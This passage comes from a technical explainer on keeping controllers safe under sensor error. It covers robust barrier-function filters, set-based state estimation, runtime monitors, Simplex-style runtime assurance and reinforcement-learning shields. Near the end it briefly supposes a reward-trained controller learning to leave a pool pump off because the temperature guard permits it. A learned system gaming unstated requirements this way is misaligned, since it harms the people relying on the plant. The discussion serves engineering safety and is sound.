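The safe set therefore had to be smaller than the area behind the line. Cosner and colleagues wrote a simple backup controller that brings the Segway upright and to a stop, then restricted the Segway to states from which one second of this controller would bring it close to a standstill without crossing the line. This restricted set is an inductive invariant because the backup manoeuvre is available from every state in it. The filter used the manoeuvre only as a prediction for testing each input, rather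 than switching to the backup controller after a failure. It ran these tests 250 times a second, each with an extra margin for sensing error.

The Segway estimated its position with a camera, and the error bound was set at 0.4 m after its estimates were compared with those of a motion-capture system. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both the estimated and true positions stayed behind it.

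The experiment shows the failure and the repair clearly, but it is not certain that the machine met every condition of the proof. The 0.4 m bound came from measurements, and a later error could have been larger. Some of the Lipschitz constants were estimated from the steepest slope found in simulation, which may miss a steeper one. The theorem also assumes that a permitted input exists in every state of the restricted set, and the paper leaves the general question of when one exists to future work. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* addresses this question by tightening the restricted set. When the estimated state is in the tightened set, the true state is in the original one, and at least one safe input is available.

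### A margin learned from simulation

The shared-action rule can prevent a moving robot from steering around an obstacle. Suppose the obstacle is almost straight ahead, and the sensing error is large enough that it could be slightly to the left or slightly to the right. Steering left is safe in some of the possible true states and steering right is safe in others, but neither is safe in all of them, so the robot has to slow down and may never get past.

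*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) proposes two filters that avoid this problem. The first splits the barrier condition into what would happen with no input and what the input adds. It evaluates the first part at the worst possible true state, but the second only at the estimated state. The robot then picks whichever side looks better from its estimate.

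This gives up the automatic guarantee, because the input may have a weaker or even the opposite effect in the true state. Rober and colleagues compensate with a check after the filter chooses an input. The controller calculates how far the input's effect could fall short in the worst possible true state. If the input passed the filter's test by at least that much, the barrier condition holds in every possible true state.

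Their second filter replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network that takes the estimated state and the error bound and returns a margin. The network first learns to imitate the margins of the worst-case filter. Further training in simulation penalises it for collisions, changes to the ordinary controller's commands and unnecessarily large margins. This filter is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee.

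Rober and colleagues tested both in simulation, running each filter 1,000 times at each error level. In one set of tests, a quadrotor had to fly around an obstacle. Some of the results at an error level of 0.3 are below.

| Filter | Runs with a collision | Runs that ran out of time | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed margin, stronger setting | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
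| Every possible state (Tan and colleagues) | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for the no-input part | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

Checking every possible state was as safe as the new filters in this test, but some runs never finished, and the computation took about 80 times as long as the learned filter's. In a simpler simulation of a robot moving on a plane, it also reached the goal much more slowly. The comparison did not include Dean and colleagues' original condition.

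The learned filter was then tested on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the test added a sideways error of 15 cm. The error bound was set to grow as the robot walked, so that it covered both errors. In ten trials with each filter, the robot hit an obstacle three times with the standard filter and never with the learned one.

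With so few trials, all three collisions would occur with the standard filter about one time in ten even if the two filters were equally reliable. The recorded paths are stronger evidence than the collision count, because they show the standard filter steering the robot correctly around the obstacles' estimated positions.

The learned filter proposes inputs but does not prove them safe. The check that Rober and colleagues derived for their other filter is valid for any input, so a controller could run it on each input the network chooses and use only those that pass. The controller would then have to do the worst-case calculation that the network was meant to avoid.

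## Using past readings to narrow the possible states and to detect a broken error bound

The pool heater's guards use only the latest reading. At a reading of 33 °C with Δ = 3, they allow for water at 30 °C, even if the previous reading and the heater's last action rule that temperature out. A controller that uses past readings and actions to keep track of which states are still possible can sometimes permit more actions, and can sometimes detect that its error bound is wrong.

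### Updating the set of possible states

The controller keeps a set S of all the temperatures the water may have. Suppose S runs from *low* to *high*, the heater changes the water's temperature by d degrees, and the temperature then drifts by at most w degrees before the next reading, r′. The controller updates S in two stages.

1. It moves the old set through the action and the drift. The water must now be between low + d − w and high + d + w.
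2. It intersects the result with the temperatures that the new reading allows, which are those from r′ − Δ to r′ + Δ.

The new limits are therefore

low′ = max(low + d − w, r′ − Δ)

high′ = min(high + d + w, r′ + Δ).

If Δ = 3 and the drift is at most 1 degree, a reading of 29 °C means the water is between 26 and 32 °C. The heater raises it by 6 degrees, to between 32 and 38 °C, and the drift widens this range to 31–39 °C. If the next reading is 33 °C, the water is also between 30 and 36 °C, so it must be between 31 and 36 °C. The shared-action rule now permits changes from −1 to 4 degrees, whereas it would permit only 0 to 4 with the latest reading alone.

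The safety proof hardly changes. If the true temperature is in S before a step, it is in the moved set afterwards. The error bound also guarantees that it is in the set given by the latest reading, so it is in the intersection of the two. This intersection is never larger than the latest reading's set, so using past readings can only add permitted actions.

The idea goes back to Witsenhausen's *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations* (1968). Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) point out that the set of possible states contains all the information from the readings about the current state, so the controller can discard the old readings.

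The controller has to intersect the sets before it allows for further drift. Suppose the old set has moved to 31–39 °C and a new reading allows 40–46 °C, so the two ranges don't overlap. If the controller first added another degree of drift to each, they would become 30–40 °C and 39–47 °C, and temperatures from 39 to 40 °C would wrongly seem possible. Rohou (2026) proves in *Contractor Filters* that, in general, intersecting first gives exactly the possible states, whereas moving the sets separately can add impossible ones because it lets the plant drift differently in each.

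### How much the past can help

In the original pool model, a plant step can change the temperature by any amount, so the moved set contains every temperature. Intersecting it with the set that the new reading allows leaves that second set unchanged. Past readings therefore don't narrow the possible temperatures, and no sequence of readings can contradict the model. Before past readings can help, the designer needs a limit on the drift that holds in the real plant.

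Even with such a limit, how much past readings narrow the range of possible temperatures depends on how much the sensing error varies. After a reading of 29 °C and a rise of 6 degrees, the expected reading is 35 °C. Any reading from 34 to 36 °C leaves the full six-degree range, and each further degree of disagreement removes one degree from it. A constant sensing error causes no disagreement, so the readings never narrow the range.

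Only the rounding, which accounts for half a degree of the pool thermometer's 3 degrees of error, changes noticeably from one reading to the next. The controller's set of possible temperatures will therefore be at least 5 degrees wide, however many readings it takes. The example above, which ended with 31–36 °C, narrowed the set as far as possible. A designer can't count on past readings to make up for a thermometer that is too inaccurate, because the guarantee also has to cover readings that don't narrow the set.

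When a plant has several variables, such as the incubator's heater and air temperatures, S is a region instead of an interval, and its exact shape can become complicated. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) describes such regions with *zonotopes*, symmetric shapes defined by a centre and a list of directions. Every new measurement lengthens the list, so the software regularly replaces the zonotope with a simpler one that contains it.

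The enlargement is safe, but a guard that uses a larger set may forbid harmless actions. Krsmanović and colleagues studied a monitor that checks whether a simulated robot arm may have entered a forbidden region. The monitor never misses a violation, but an enlarged set can cause false alarms. They reduced these by choosing among four simplification methods at each step instead of always using the same one. When the set is used to detect broken assumptions, enlarging it can instead hide a contradiction, but can't create one.

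### When no possible state is left

Suppose the reading after the six-degree rise is 45 °C instead of 33 °C. It allows 42 to 48 °C, but the earlier reading, the action and the drift allow only 31 to 39 °C. No temperature fits both ranges, so at least one assumption has failed. One of the readings may be wrong by more than 3 degrees, the heater may not have delivered the 6 degrees, or the water may have drifted by more than 1 degree. Any reading below 28 °C or above 42 °C would also show that an assumption has failed.

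The empty set doesn't show which assumption failed. The water is between 31 and 39 °C if only the latest reading is wrong, but between 42 and 48 °C if that reading is right. No single change is safe at both 31 and 48 °C, so the heater has to hand over control.

The software must check for an empty set before it evaluates the guards, because every action passes the shared-action rule when there are no possible true states. The formula for d also fails. With low′ = 42 and high′ = 39, it permits changes from −12 to 1, and a drop of 12 degrees could take the water from 31 to 19 °C.

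A very small set of possible states can also be a sign that the error bound is broken. A reading of 42 °C would leave 39 °C as the only possible temperature, and the controller would act as if it knew the temperature exactly. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026), which is about locating objects from measured distances, likewise reports that bad measurements make the set of possible positions smaller or empty.

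Past readings can prolong the effect of a fault. Suppose the water is at 36 °C after the six-degree rise, but the thermometer fails and shows 41 °C. The set is then 38–39 °C, which is wrong but not empty. The heater lowers the temperature by 3 degrees, to 33 °C, and the thermometer, working again, shows 33 °C. The updated set is 34–36 °C, so the guard permits a drop of 4 degrees, which would take the water to 29 °C. A guard that used only the latest reading would have permitted no drop.

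### Tolerating a few bad readings

Rohou's method avoids this problem by assuming that at most q of the last ℓ readings break the error bound. It keeps every state that agrees with at least ℓ − q of those ℓ readings.

Suppose one of the three readings in the last example is bad. After allowing for the heater's actions and the drift since each reading, the readings of 29, 41 and 33 °C imply that the water is now at 27–37, 34–42 and 30–36 °C respectively. Only temperatures from 30 to 37 °C lie in at least two of these ranges. This set contains the true temperature, 33 °C, and permits changes of 0 to 3 degrees, all of which are safe.

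The set is one degree wider than the latest reading alone would give, because the latest reading might be the bad one. The designer also needs a reason to trust the limit q, because if two of the three readings were bad, the set could exclude the true temperature again.

### Checking the model while the plant runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a verified model into a monitor for the real plant. The monitor checks whether the model allows the change between successive observations. If it doesn't, the safety proof may no longer apply, and a fallback controller takes over. The original monitors assumed exact observations, but Mitsch and Platzer extended them in a 2018 paper to sensors with bounded error.

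With an inexact sensor, the controller may take an action only if it is safe for *every* possible true value. The monitor must instead check whether *some* possible true value explains the readings, because requiring every value to fit would raise alarms in normal operation. For example, after a reading of 29 °C and a rise of 6 degrees, water that started at 32 °C would now be at 37 °C or above. A reading of 33 °C rules that out, but this only means that the water did not start at 32 °C.

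The value that explains the readings may not be the true one, so the monitor alone can't guarantee safety. Mitsch and Platzer therefore also require the controller to be *contraction-safe*. If J is the inductive invariant, this means that

(J holds for every value within Δ of r) → [ctrl; plant; new reading r′] (J holds for every value within Δ of r′).

The designer proves this before the system runs, for every action the controller may choose and every reading that may follow. During operation, the monitor only has to check that the readings fit the model.

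Contraction safety can require a much more accurate sensor than the shared-action rule does. Suppose the pool had to be between 30 and 40 °C at every reading, and the heater aimed for 35 °C. The water could be Δ + w degrees from 35 °C, the next reading could be another Δ away, and J would have to hold for values up to Δ beyond that reading. This requires 3Δ + w ≤ 5. If the drift w were 1 degree, Δ could be at most about 1.3.

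A controller that stores its set S would need only Δ + w ≤ 5, so it could tolerate an error of 4 degrees. The previous step already established that the water is in the safe band, so the controller can exclude values outside the band even if they are close to the new reading.

### Comparing readings in pairs

The simplest of these monitors compares each reading with the one before. It passes if some value within Δ of the old reading could have led, according to the model, to a value within Δ of the new one. For the pool, the test is

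|r′ − (r + d)| ≤ 2Δ + w.

With Δ = 3 and w = 1, a reading may therefore differ from the expected one by up to 7 degrees.

The monitor starts afresh from each reading, so its explanations need not fit together. It may explain a reading of 33 °C as water that has just reached 30 °C, then explain the next reading by assuming that the water was at 36 °C. Such jumps can add up. Mitsch and Platzer show that over n steps the true value can move away from the model's prediction by up to

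2Δ(n + 1)

without an alarm. With Δ = 3, that is 12 degrees after one step and 36 degrees after five, in addition to any drift the model allows.

### The rolling estimator

To detect gradual changes earlier, Mitsch and Platzer add a *rolling state estimator*. It stores two numbers, l and u, which limit how far the true value can be below or above the latest reading. At first they are −Δ and Δ. The estimator must keep the true value within its limits, never exceed the sensor's error bound and never let the range get wider. If the model predicts a change of z between two readings, the following update does this:

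l′ = max(−Δ, r + l + z − r′)

u′ = min(Δ, r + u + z − r′).

This is the earlier set update without drift, with the bounds measured from the latest reading. If the water warms by exactly 6 degrees between readings of 29 and 33 °C, l′ is −1 and u′ is 3, so the water is between 32 and 36 °C. With a drift of up to 1 degree, l′ must be −2, which gives 31–36 °C as before. Unknown drift can also widen the range from one step to the next, which the proof for the rolling estimator does not allow. The pool therefore needs the general set update.

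Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the difference with the pilot who must avoid an intruder aircraft. In the model, the intruder flies at a constant speed. Its true speed is 0.5, and the sensor's error is at most 0.1. The first six readings vary normally, with two consecutive ones at opposite ends of the error range. The intruder's speed then starts to change, which violates the model.

The pairwise monitor accepts the next two readings because each is within 0.2 of the one before. It raises an alarm only at the third, which differs from the second by more than 0.2. The rolling estimator can detect the change sooner. After readings of 0.4 and 0.6, the only constant speed consistent with both is 0.5, so any later reading outside 0.4–0.6 contradicts the model.

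The size of these monitors and the time needed to generate them vary widely between models. With sensor error included, a monitor for a water tank took about 4 seconds to generate and contained 100 operators. One for a train took 11 seconds and contained 206, one for road traffic took under two minutes and contained 877, and one for a ground robot took about 32 minutes and contained 10,980.

### Why a Kalman filter does not give a worst-case bound

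A Kalman filter, like the one in the incubator, also uses past readings, and engineers can calculate a 95% confidence interval from its results. Even if the filter's assumptions are correct, the true value is outside this interval 5% of the time.

The interval can be much less reliable if the sensor has a constant error. Suppose the pool's temperature is steady and the controller averages 100 readings. The thermometer's standard deviation is about 1.08 °C, so if the errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 °C and a 95% interval of about ±0.2 °C. But if calibration and sensor drift make every reading 2.5 °C too low, the average is also about 2.5 °C too low, and the interval doesn't contain the true temperature. The set update would still leave a range of at least 5 °C that contains it.

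Bertsekas and Rhodes considered linear plants with a limit on the total squared size of all disturbances and errors over a run. They found that the set of possible states is then an ellipsoid whose centre and shape follow the same equations as a Kalman filter's estimate and spread.

In the set method, each disagreement between a reading and the prediction uses up part of the total error allowed, so the ellipsoid shrinks. If the disagreements exceed that total, no possible state is left. The Kalman filter's spread in such a problem does not depend on the readings, so it is the same even when they contradict the model.

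If the assumption instead limits the error in each reading, such as Δ = 3, the exact set of possible states is generally not an ellipsoid, but Bertsekas and Rhodes show how to calculate an ellipsoid that contains it. A designer can therefore use equations similar to a Kalman filter's, as long as the ellipsoid's size comes from the error bounds and not from a confidence level.

Rohou tested the effect of a constant error on a *particle filter*, which represents a probability distribution with many sample states. A simulated robot estimated its position from measurements of its heading, speed and distance from a beacon. Every eighth distance measurement was a deliberate outlier. All other errors stayed within fixed bounds, but Rohou gave them a constant bias that the filters didn't model. A run of the particle filter counted as a success if at least one of its 100,000 samples was within 5 m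 of the true position every time a measurement arrived.

The particle filter succeeded in 99% of runs without bias and in 61% with a bias of 15% of the error bound. With a bias of 35% or more, it never succeeded. The set method, which allowed for two bad readings in any ten, kept the true position within its set in every run, as expected, because the simulated errors always satisfied its assumptions. The experiment shows that a small, constant bias can mislead a filter that assumes there is none, but it does not show how often real sensors stay within their bounds.

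### Faults that fit the model

The set method can also fail without warning. Suppose the pool's thermometer always reads 5 degrees too low, but the designer assumed Δ = 3. When the water is at 34 °C, the reading is 29 °C, and the guard permits a rise of 8 degrees, which takes the water to 42 °C. The next reading is 37 °C, which matches the predicted value, so the set of possible states never becomes empty even though it never contains the true temperature.

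The fault stays hidden because the pool model limits only how much the temperature changes between readings. A thermometer whose error grows by up to 1 degree per step can also go undetected, because the controller can't distinguish the growing error from a real change in water temperature.

Mitsch and Platzer exclude such faults by assuming that every reading is within the stated error bound, and suggest combining several sensors to ensure this. If the readings of two pool thermometers with Δ = 3 differ by more than 6 degrees, they cannot both be within the bound. Comparing the readings would not reveal an error that both thermometers share, for example because the same laboratory calibrated both incorrectly.

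A known temperature can reveal an error that both thermometers share. If the pool goes long enough without heating or incoming water and the surrounding air stays at 20 °C, the water settles close to 20 °C. Two thermometers that both read 5 degrees too low would then show about 15 °C, which is outside their error bound. The pool model has no such reference temperature, so the designer has to add one or check the thermometers against a more accurate instrument.

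## Placing the guard around a learned controller

The heater's safety proof covers every change the guard permits, however the controller chooses among them. An unverified program, such as a neural network trained to save energy, can therefore make the choice, as long as the guard checks each choice before the heater carries it out. Engineers call this *runtime assurance*.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, which required no proof about the pilot's behavior, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

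### The Simplex architecture

The classic form of runtime assurance is the *Simplex architecture*. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, which describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Each step works as follows.

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. The guard tests the proposal against the possible true states.
3. If the proposal passes, the plant receives it. If it fails, a fallback controller that the designer has shown to be safe acts instead.

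Only the guard and the fallback controller need a proof. The designer can retrain the network or replace it with a larger one without changing the proof.

The guard has to sit between the controller and the heater. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback controller preserves the inductive invariant if it replaces a refused action before that action has any physical effect. When the plant departs from its model, the monitor can detect this only afterwards, from the next readings. In their guarantee for that case, they assume that the fallback controller steps in at the moment the departure begins.

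### Clipping or falling back

Suppose the pool thermometer shows 29 °C and the learned controller proposes a rise of 9 degrees. With Δ = 3, the guard permits only rises of 4 to 8 degrees, so it rejects the proposal. The designer can have the proposal *clipped* to the nearest permitted change, 8 degrees, as the Segway's safety filter did with its inputs. Or the heater can use a fallback controller that always aims for 35 °C by setting d = 35 − r, which is 6 degrees here.

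Both changes are safe, but they leave different margins. After a rise of 8 degrees the water is between 34 and 40 °C, so any error beyond the assumed 3 degrees could take it over the limit. After a rise of 6 degrees it is between 32 and 38 °C, and the fallback would still be safe if the thermometer were wrong by 5 degrees. A designer who prefers clipping can recover some of this margin by clipping to a narrower range, such as 5 to 7 degrees, which covers an error of 4.

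Clipping stays closer than the fallback to the learned controller's proposal. If the controller proposed 38 °C because electricity was cheap at that hour, 37 °C serves that purpose better than the fallback's 35 °C. Clipping also avoids sudden jumps. If the controller keeps proposing a rise of 8 degrees while the reading flickers between 29 and 30 °C, the guard permits that rise at 29 °C but only 3 to 7 degrees at 30 °C. With clipping, the rise alternates between 8 and 7 degrees, while with the fallback it alternates between 8 and 5.

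Engineers call this rapid alternation *chatter*, and they disagree about which design is more prone to it. Hobbs and colleagues attribute it to switching and warn that it can wear out actuators. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to safety filters, whose constraints can turn on and off repeatedly near the edge of the safe set. For the heater, Hobbs and colleagues are right, because the clipped change never moves by more than the reading does. But in a plant with complicated dynamics, the nearest permitted action may jump when the state changes slightly.

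The stronger argument against clipping is that it takes more computation. A fallback design only has to check whether the proposed action passes, whereas clipping has to search for the nearest action that does. For the heater, this search takes one line of arithmetic. But Jäger and colleagues point out that for many nonlinear machines it means solving a hard optimisation problem in every control cycle, with no guarantee that the software finishes in time. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for when the search finds nothing, so a designer who clips usually needs a fallback controller anyway.

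A third option, *blending*, sends the plant a weighted average of the two controllers' actions, with more weight on the fallback as the plant approaches a limit. The average needs its own check because it can still be unsafe. With three quarters of the weight on the learned controller, the heater would raise the water by 8.25 degrees, which the guard forbids. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average action may steer the vehicle straight into it.

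The designer also has to decide when to return control to the learned controller. An *unlatched* system does so as soon as a proposal passes the guard. A *latched* system waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed time or an operator's approval. The heater doesn't need a latch for safety, since the guard checks every step. But a network that fails the check ten times in a row is probably broken, and someone should inspect it.

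### When the fallback needs several steps

The heater's fallback works from any temperature, so the guard never has to keep it available. Other machines, such as the Segway, have a fallback that works only from a certain set of states. Their guard may permit a proposal only if the machine will still be in this set afterwards. When the guard refuses a proposal, the machine is already in the set, so the fallback is safe to use.

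As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the designer can compute this set in advance, or the software can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. Simulation is often feasible for machines whose safe set is too complicated to compute, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. With simulation, the fallback controller need not be trustworthy either, because if it fails to produce a new safe manoeuvre, the machine can carry out the last one that passed the check.

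The estimated set is usually smaller than the real one, so the guard takes control away from the learned controller earlier than necessary. Jäger and colleagues reduce these early takeovers by giving the system several fallback controllers, each of which can recover from different states. They tested the design on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned to follow a path by imitating examples. Deciding whether to switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle.

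Intervening too early can reduce safety as well as performance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn off the F-16's automatic recovery system. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work.

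### Shielding as a game

*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. An untrained controller tries many actions at random, so a real machine needs protection both during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) provides this protection with a *shield*, a component that allows only actions computed to be safe.

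They compute the shield by solving a game like the one between Eve and Adam, except that the controller knows the exact state. The controller plays against the environment, which may do anything that a simplified model of the plant allows. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is in the winning region.

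The example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off up to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres can flow in over three seconds, which would take 94 litres to the 100-litre limit. If the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because once closed, the valve must stay closed while up to 3 litres flow out. The algorithm found both thresholds automatically by solving a game with 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

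A shield has the same form as a guard, since both assign a set of permitted actions to each state. The winning region is an inductive invariant, because it contains no unsafe state and every permitted action keeps the system inside it. It is the largest such invariant, so no safe guard for the same model can permit more. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by showing that, for each action the shield blocks, some environment that fits the model could cause a violation after that action.

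The two approaches differ in where the invariant comes from. The designer of the slow heater had to find the condition T + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 40 by thinking several steps ahead. Solving the game for a whole-degree version of that heater would produce the same condition as a list of states. But the game requires a finite model with fixed numbers, whereas the algebra covers infinitely many temperatures and any error bound at once. The game would add nothing for the ordinary heater, because its guard only has to account for the next step.

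### Filtering before or after the learner chooses

A shield can act before the learner chooses by giving it a list of safe actions. At a reading of 29 °C, the heater's learner would choose only among rises of 4 to 8 degrees. Alternatively, the shield can act after the learner chooses and replace an unsafe action. This also works for a finished controller that nobody can modify and that may not have access to the list.

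Ordinary guards leave open how a learner that is still training should learn from an action the shield has replaced. For example, the learner proposes 9 degrees, the heater delivers 6, and the result earns a reward. If the learner credits that reward to 9, it may keep proposing 9 indefinitely, which is harmless while the shield is there. If it instead records a penalty for 9, it tends to avoid proposing 9 but isn't guaranteed to stop. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

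In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot had to visit two regions of a grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. Only one learner found the best route. At each step, it gave the shield a ranked list of three actions, and it received no penalty for unsafe ones. The shield used the highest-ranked safe action, and the learner could learn from several of its choices at once. In another test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It never crashed with a shield, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

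### Shielding an uncertain state

These shields need the exact state. One way to adapt them to an uncertain state is to *intersect*, that is, to apply the shared-action rule to the actions an exact-state shield permits. This is easy to add to an existing shield, but it can lead the plant into a situation where the rule permits no action.

Suppose a driverless boat is travelling down a river that splits into two branches, one of which ends in a weir. The weir may be on the left or the right. The current at the fork is too strong for the boat to stop or turn back. Before the fork, the boat can keep to the middle of the river or follow the bank, where a sign shows which branch is safe.

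An exact-state shield permits both routes to the fork. Keeping to the middle is safe wherever the weir is, because a controller that knew its position would take the other branch. The intersection therefore permits keeping to the middle too. But a boat that does so reaches the fork with the position of the weir still unknown. The only safe action there is to turn away from the weir, and no single turn is safe for both possible positions. The controller therefore has no permitted action, and the current takes the boat into one of the branches.

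The alternative is to solve the game over *sets* of possible states, as in the games with beliefs described earlier. The algorithm first deletes the set "at the fork, weir on the left or the right", because no action from it is safe. It then forbids keeping to the middle, which leads to that set. Following the bank leads to the fork with the weir's position known, so the algorithm still allows it.

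| What the controller knows | Intersecting permits | Solving over sets permits |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fork, weir on either side | Middle or bank | Bank |
| At the fork, weir on either side | Nothing | Nothing, but the boat never gets here |
| At the fork, weir on the left | Right | Right |
| At the fork, weir on the right | Left | Left |

Intersecting can permit unsafe actions because the exact-state shield is computed as if the controller will know the state at every later step. Solving over sets accounts for what the controller will know. It never permits an action that the intersection forbids, because a plan that works without knowing the state also works when the state is known.

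For the pool heater, intersecting the actions is enough when Δ is at most 5, because every reading then has a shared action and no permitted change can leave the heater without a permitted action later. For another plant, a designer who intersects the actions of an exact-state shield has to prove that every set of states the plant can reach has a shared action. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also starts from an exact-state shield, but adapts it using bounds on how likely each observation is.

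### Training with a shield over sets

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined a shield over sets of states with the neural-network learners of the time. The software tracks the set of possible states, which the paper calls the *belief support*. Updating this set requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities.

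A shield that only has to avoid bad states may block every action, just as a heater whose guards are never true preserves its invariant. Carr and colleagues therefore also required that the learner always be able to reach its goal, which needs a more accurate model. A model used only to avoid bad states may contain transitions that never happen in reality, since they only make the shield stricter. But such a transition could be the model's only route to the goal, so a model used to keep the goal reachable must contain exactly the real transitions.

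The experiments tested the shield in six small grid worlds, where a simulated robot had to avoid traps, other robots or running out of fuel while seeing only part of its surroundings. The table gives the number of violations for one learning method over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds, with at most one violation possible per episode.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
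|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield suddenly removed | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield gradually removed | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theory, because the simulated worlds behaved exactly as the shield's model did. The rows for removed shields are more informative. A learner that has always had a shield has had no incentive to avoid the actions it blocks, so suddenly removing the shield leads to many violations. Gradual removal exposes the learner to the consequences of those actions over time, but some violations remain, so a machine that can injure someone must keep its shield.

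Carr and colleagues also gave some learners the belief support without the shield. These learned faster than those given only the current observation. They still took unsafe actions, because the belief support only shows where the robot may be, and an untrained learner hasn't yet learned what its actions will lead to.

The shield often sped up learning. In a maze with traps, a robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With one, it survived and reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, so the learner had successes to learn from. In a world where the robot had to escape a faster robot, the shield made little difference to performance because it seldom blocked a move. When the shield did block one, the robot could scan the whole grid to narrow down the other robot's position, much as the boat could read the sign.

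### Building a large shield from small ones

A large model has too many sets of possible states to compute a single shield for the whole model. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into overlapping parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. An action is permitted only if every local shield permits it for the possible states in its part.

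On a maze with 101 states, this cut the computing time from 598 to 55 seconds. On a pursuit task with 49,235 states, the single shield was unfinished after 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours), while the local shields took 4,601 seconds in total. The paper describes the gain as two orders of magnitude in size, but among the models whose size it lists, the largest with local shields is only about five times as large as the largest with a single shield for the same task.

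Combining the local shields again requires intersecting the sets of actions they permit, and the intersection can be empty. Suppose the robot may be in either of two quarters, and it must go left in one and right in the other. Each local shield permits an action, but they have none in common. The paper proves that no permitted action leads to a forbidden state, but not that a permitted action always exists. In the experiments, learners with local shields had no violations and reached their goal in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% with a single shield and 25% with no shield. After training, both kinds of shielded learner succeeded in 95% of runs.

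The researchers also chose the parts by hand, using the symmetry of each grid. They suggest automatically dividing a model where few transitions connect its regions, but leave this to future work.

### What the guard leaves to the designer

A guard can make a controller's actions safe without making them useful. If the heater's network broke and always proposed the largest possible rise, clipping would hold the target at 37 °C, which is safe, but the energy bill would be high. The only sign of the fault in the guard's log would be a long series of refusals. In Carr and colleagues' escape task, a robot that moved at random behind a shield reached the exit only 8% of the time. A designer still has to test how well the learned controller does its job, and should count how often the guard intervenes.

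The guard also relies on its model of the plant. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the controller automatically wins as soon as the environment does something the model excludes, so the shield is not designed to handle such an event. For example, if the water tank's valve could let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could fill the tank to 102.

Finally, the guard enforces only the requirements that someone wrote down. The F-16's system must prevent collisions with the ground, but it must also not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling. A guard built from the collision requirement alone would permit a sudden pull-up a few metres from the tanker.

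Learned controllers make such omissions more dangerous because training favours whatever earns the most reward. If the pool's controller could also switch the circulation pump and were rewarded for saving energy, it might learn to leave the pump off. The temperature guard would allow this, even though disinfectant would no longer reach all of the water.

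## When the error bound holds only with some probability

The way a thermometer works limits its error, but nothing similar limits the error of a neural network that estimates a state from camera images. Glare or a shadow can lead to an estimate that an aircraft is at the left edge of a taxiway when it is at the right edge. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers bounded sensor noise an impractical assumption for learned perception, which can fail badly in places unlike its training data.

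A designer could still state a true worst-case bound for such a network, but it would often have to include nearly every state, and the shared-action rule would then permit no action. Leaving out the rare large errors makes the bound useful but sometimes wrong. The designer then needs to know how often it will be wrong and how this affects the safety of a whole run.

### Calibrating a network with conformal prediction

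*Conformal prediction* finds an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose the pool has an accurate dial thermometer, and a network reads the dial from camera images. Staff take 99 images, note the true temperature each time and sort the network's errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 °C, the next error will be at most 1.2 °C with probability at least 95%.

This follows from counting. If the next image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted. It exceeds the 95th smallest old error only if it takes one of the last five places. In general, for n calibration errors and an accepted failure probability α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The only assumption is that the old and new examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order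 of them is equally likely. The errors don't have to follow a bell-shaped curve, and nobody has to understand how the network works.

Higher confidence requires more data. Since k can't be larger than n, a 99.5% bound needs at least 199 images. The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the staff might have collected. With 99 images, the probability that the bound from any one set holds typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

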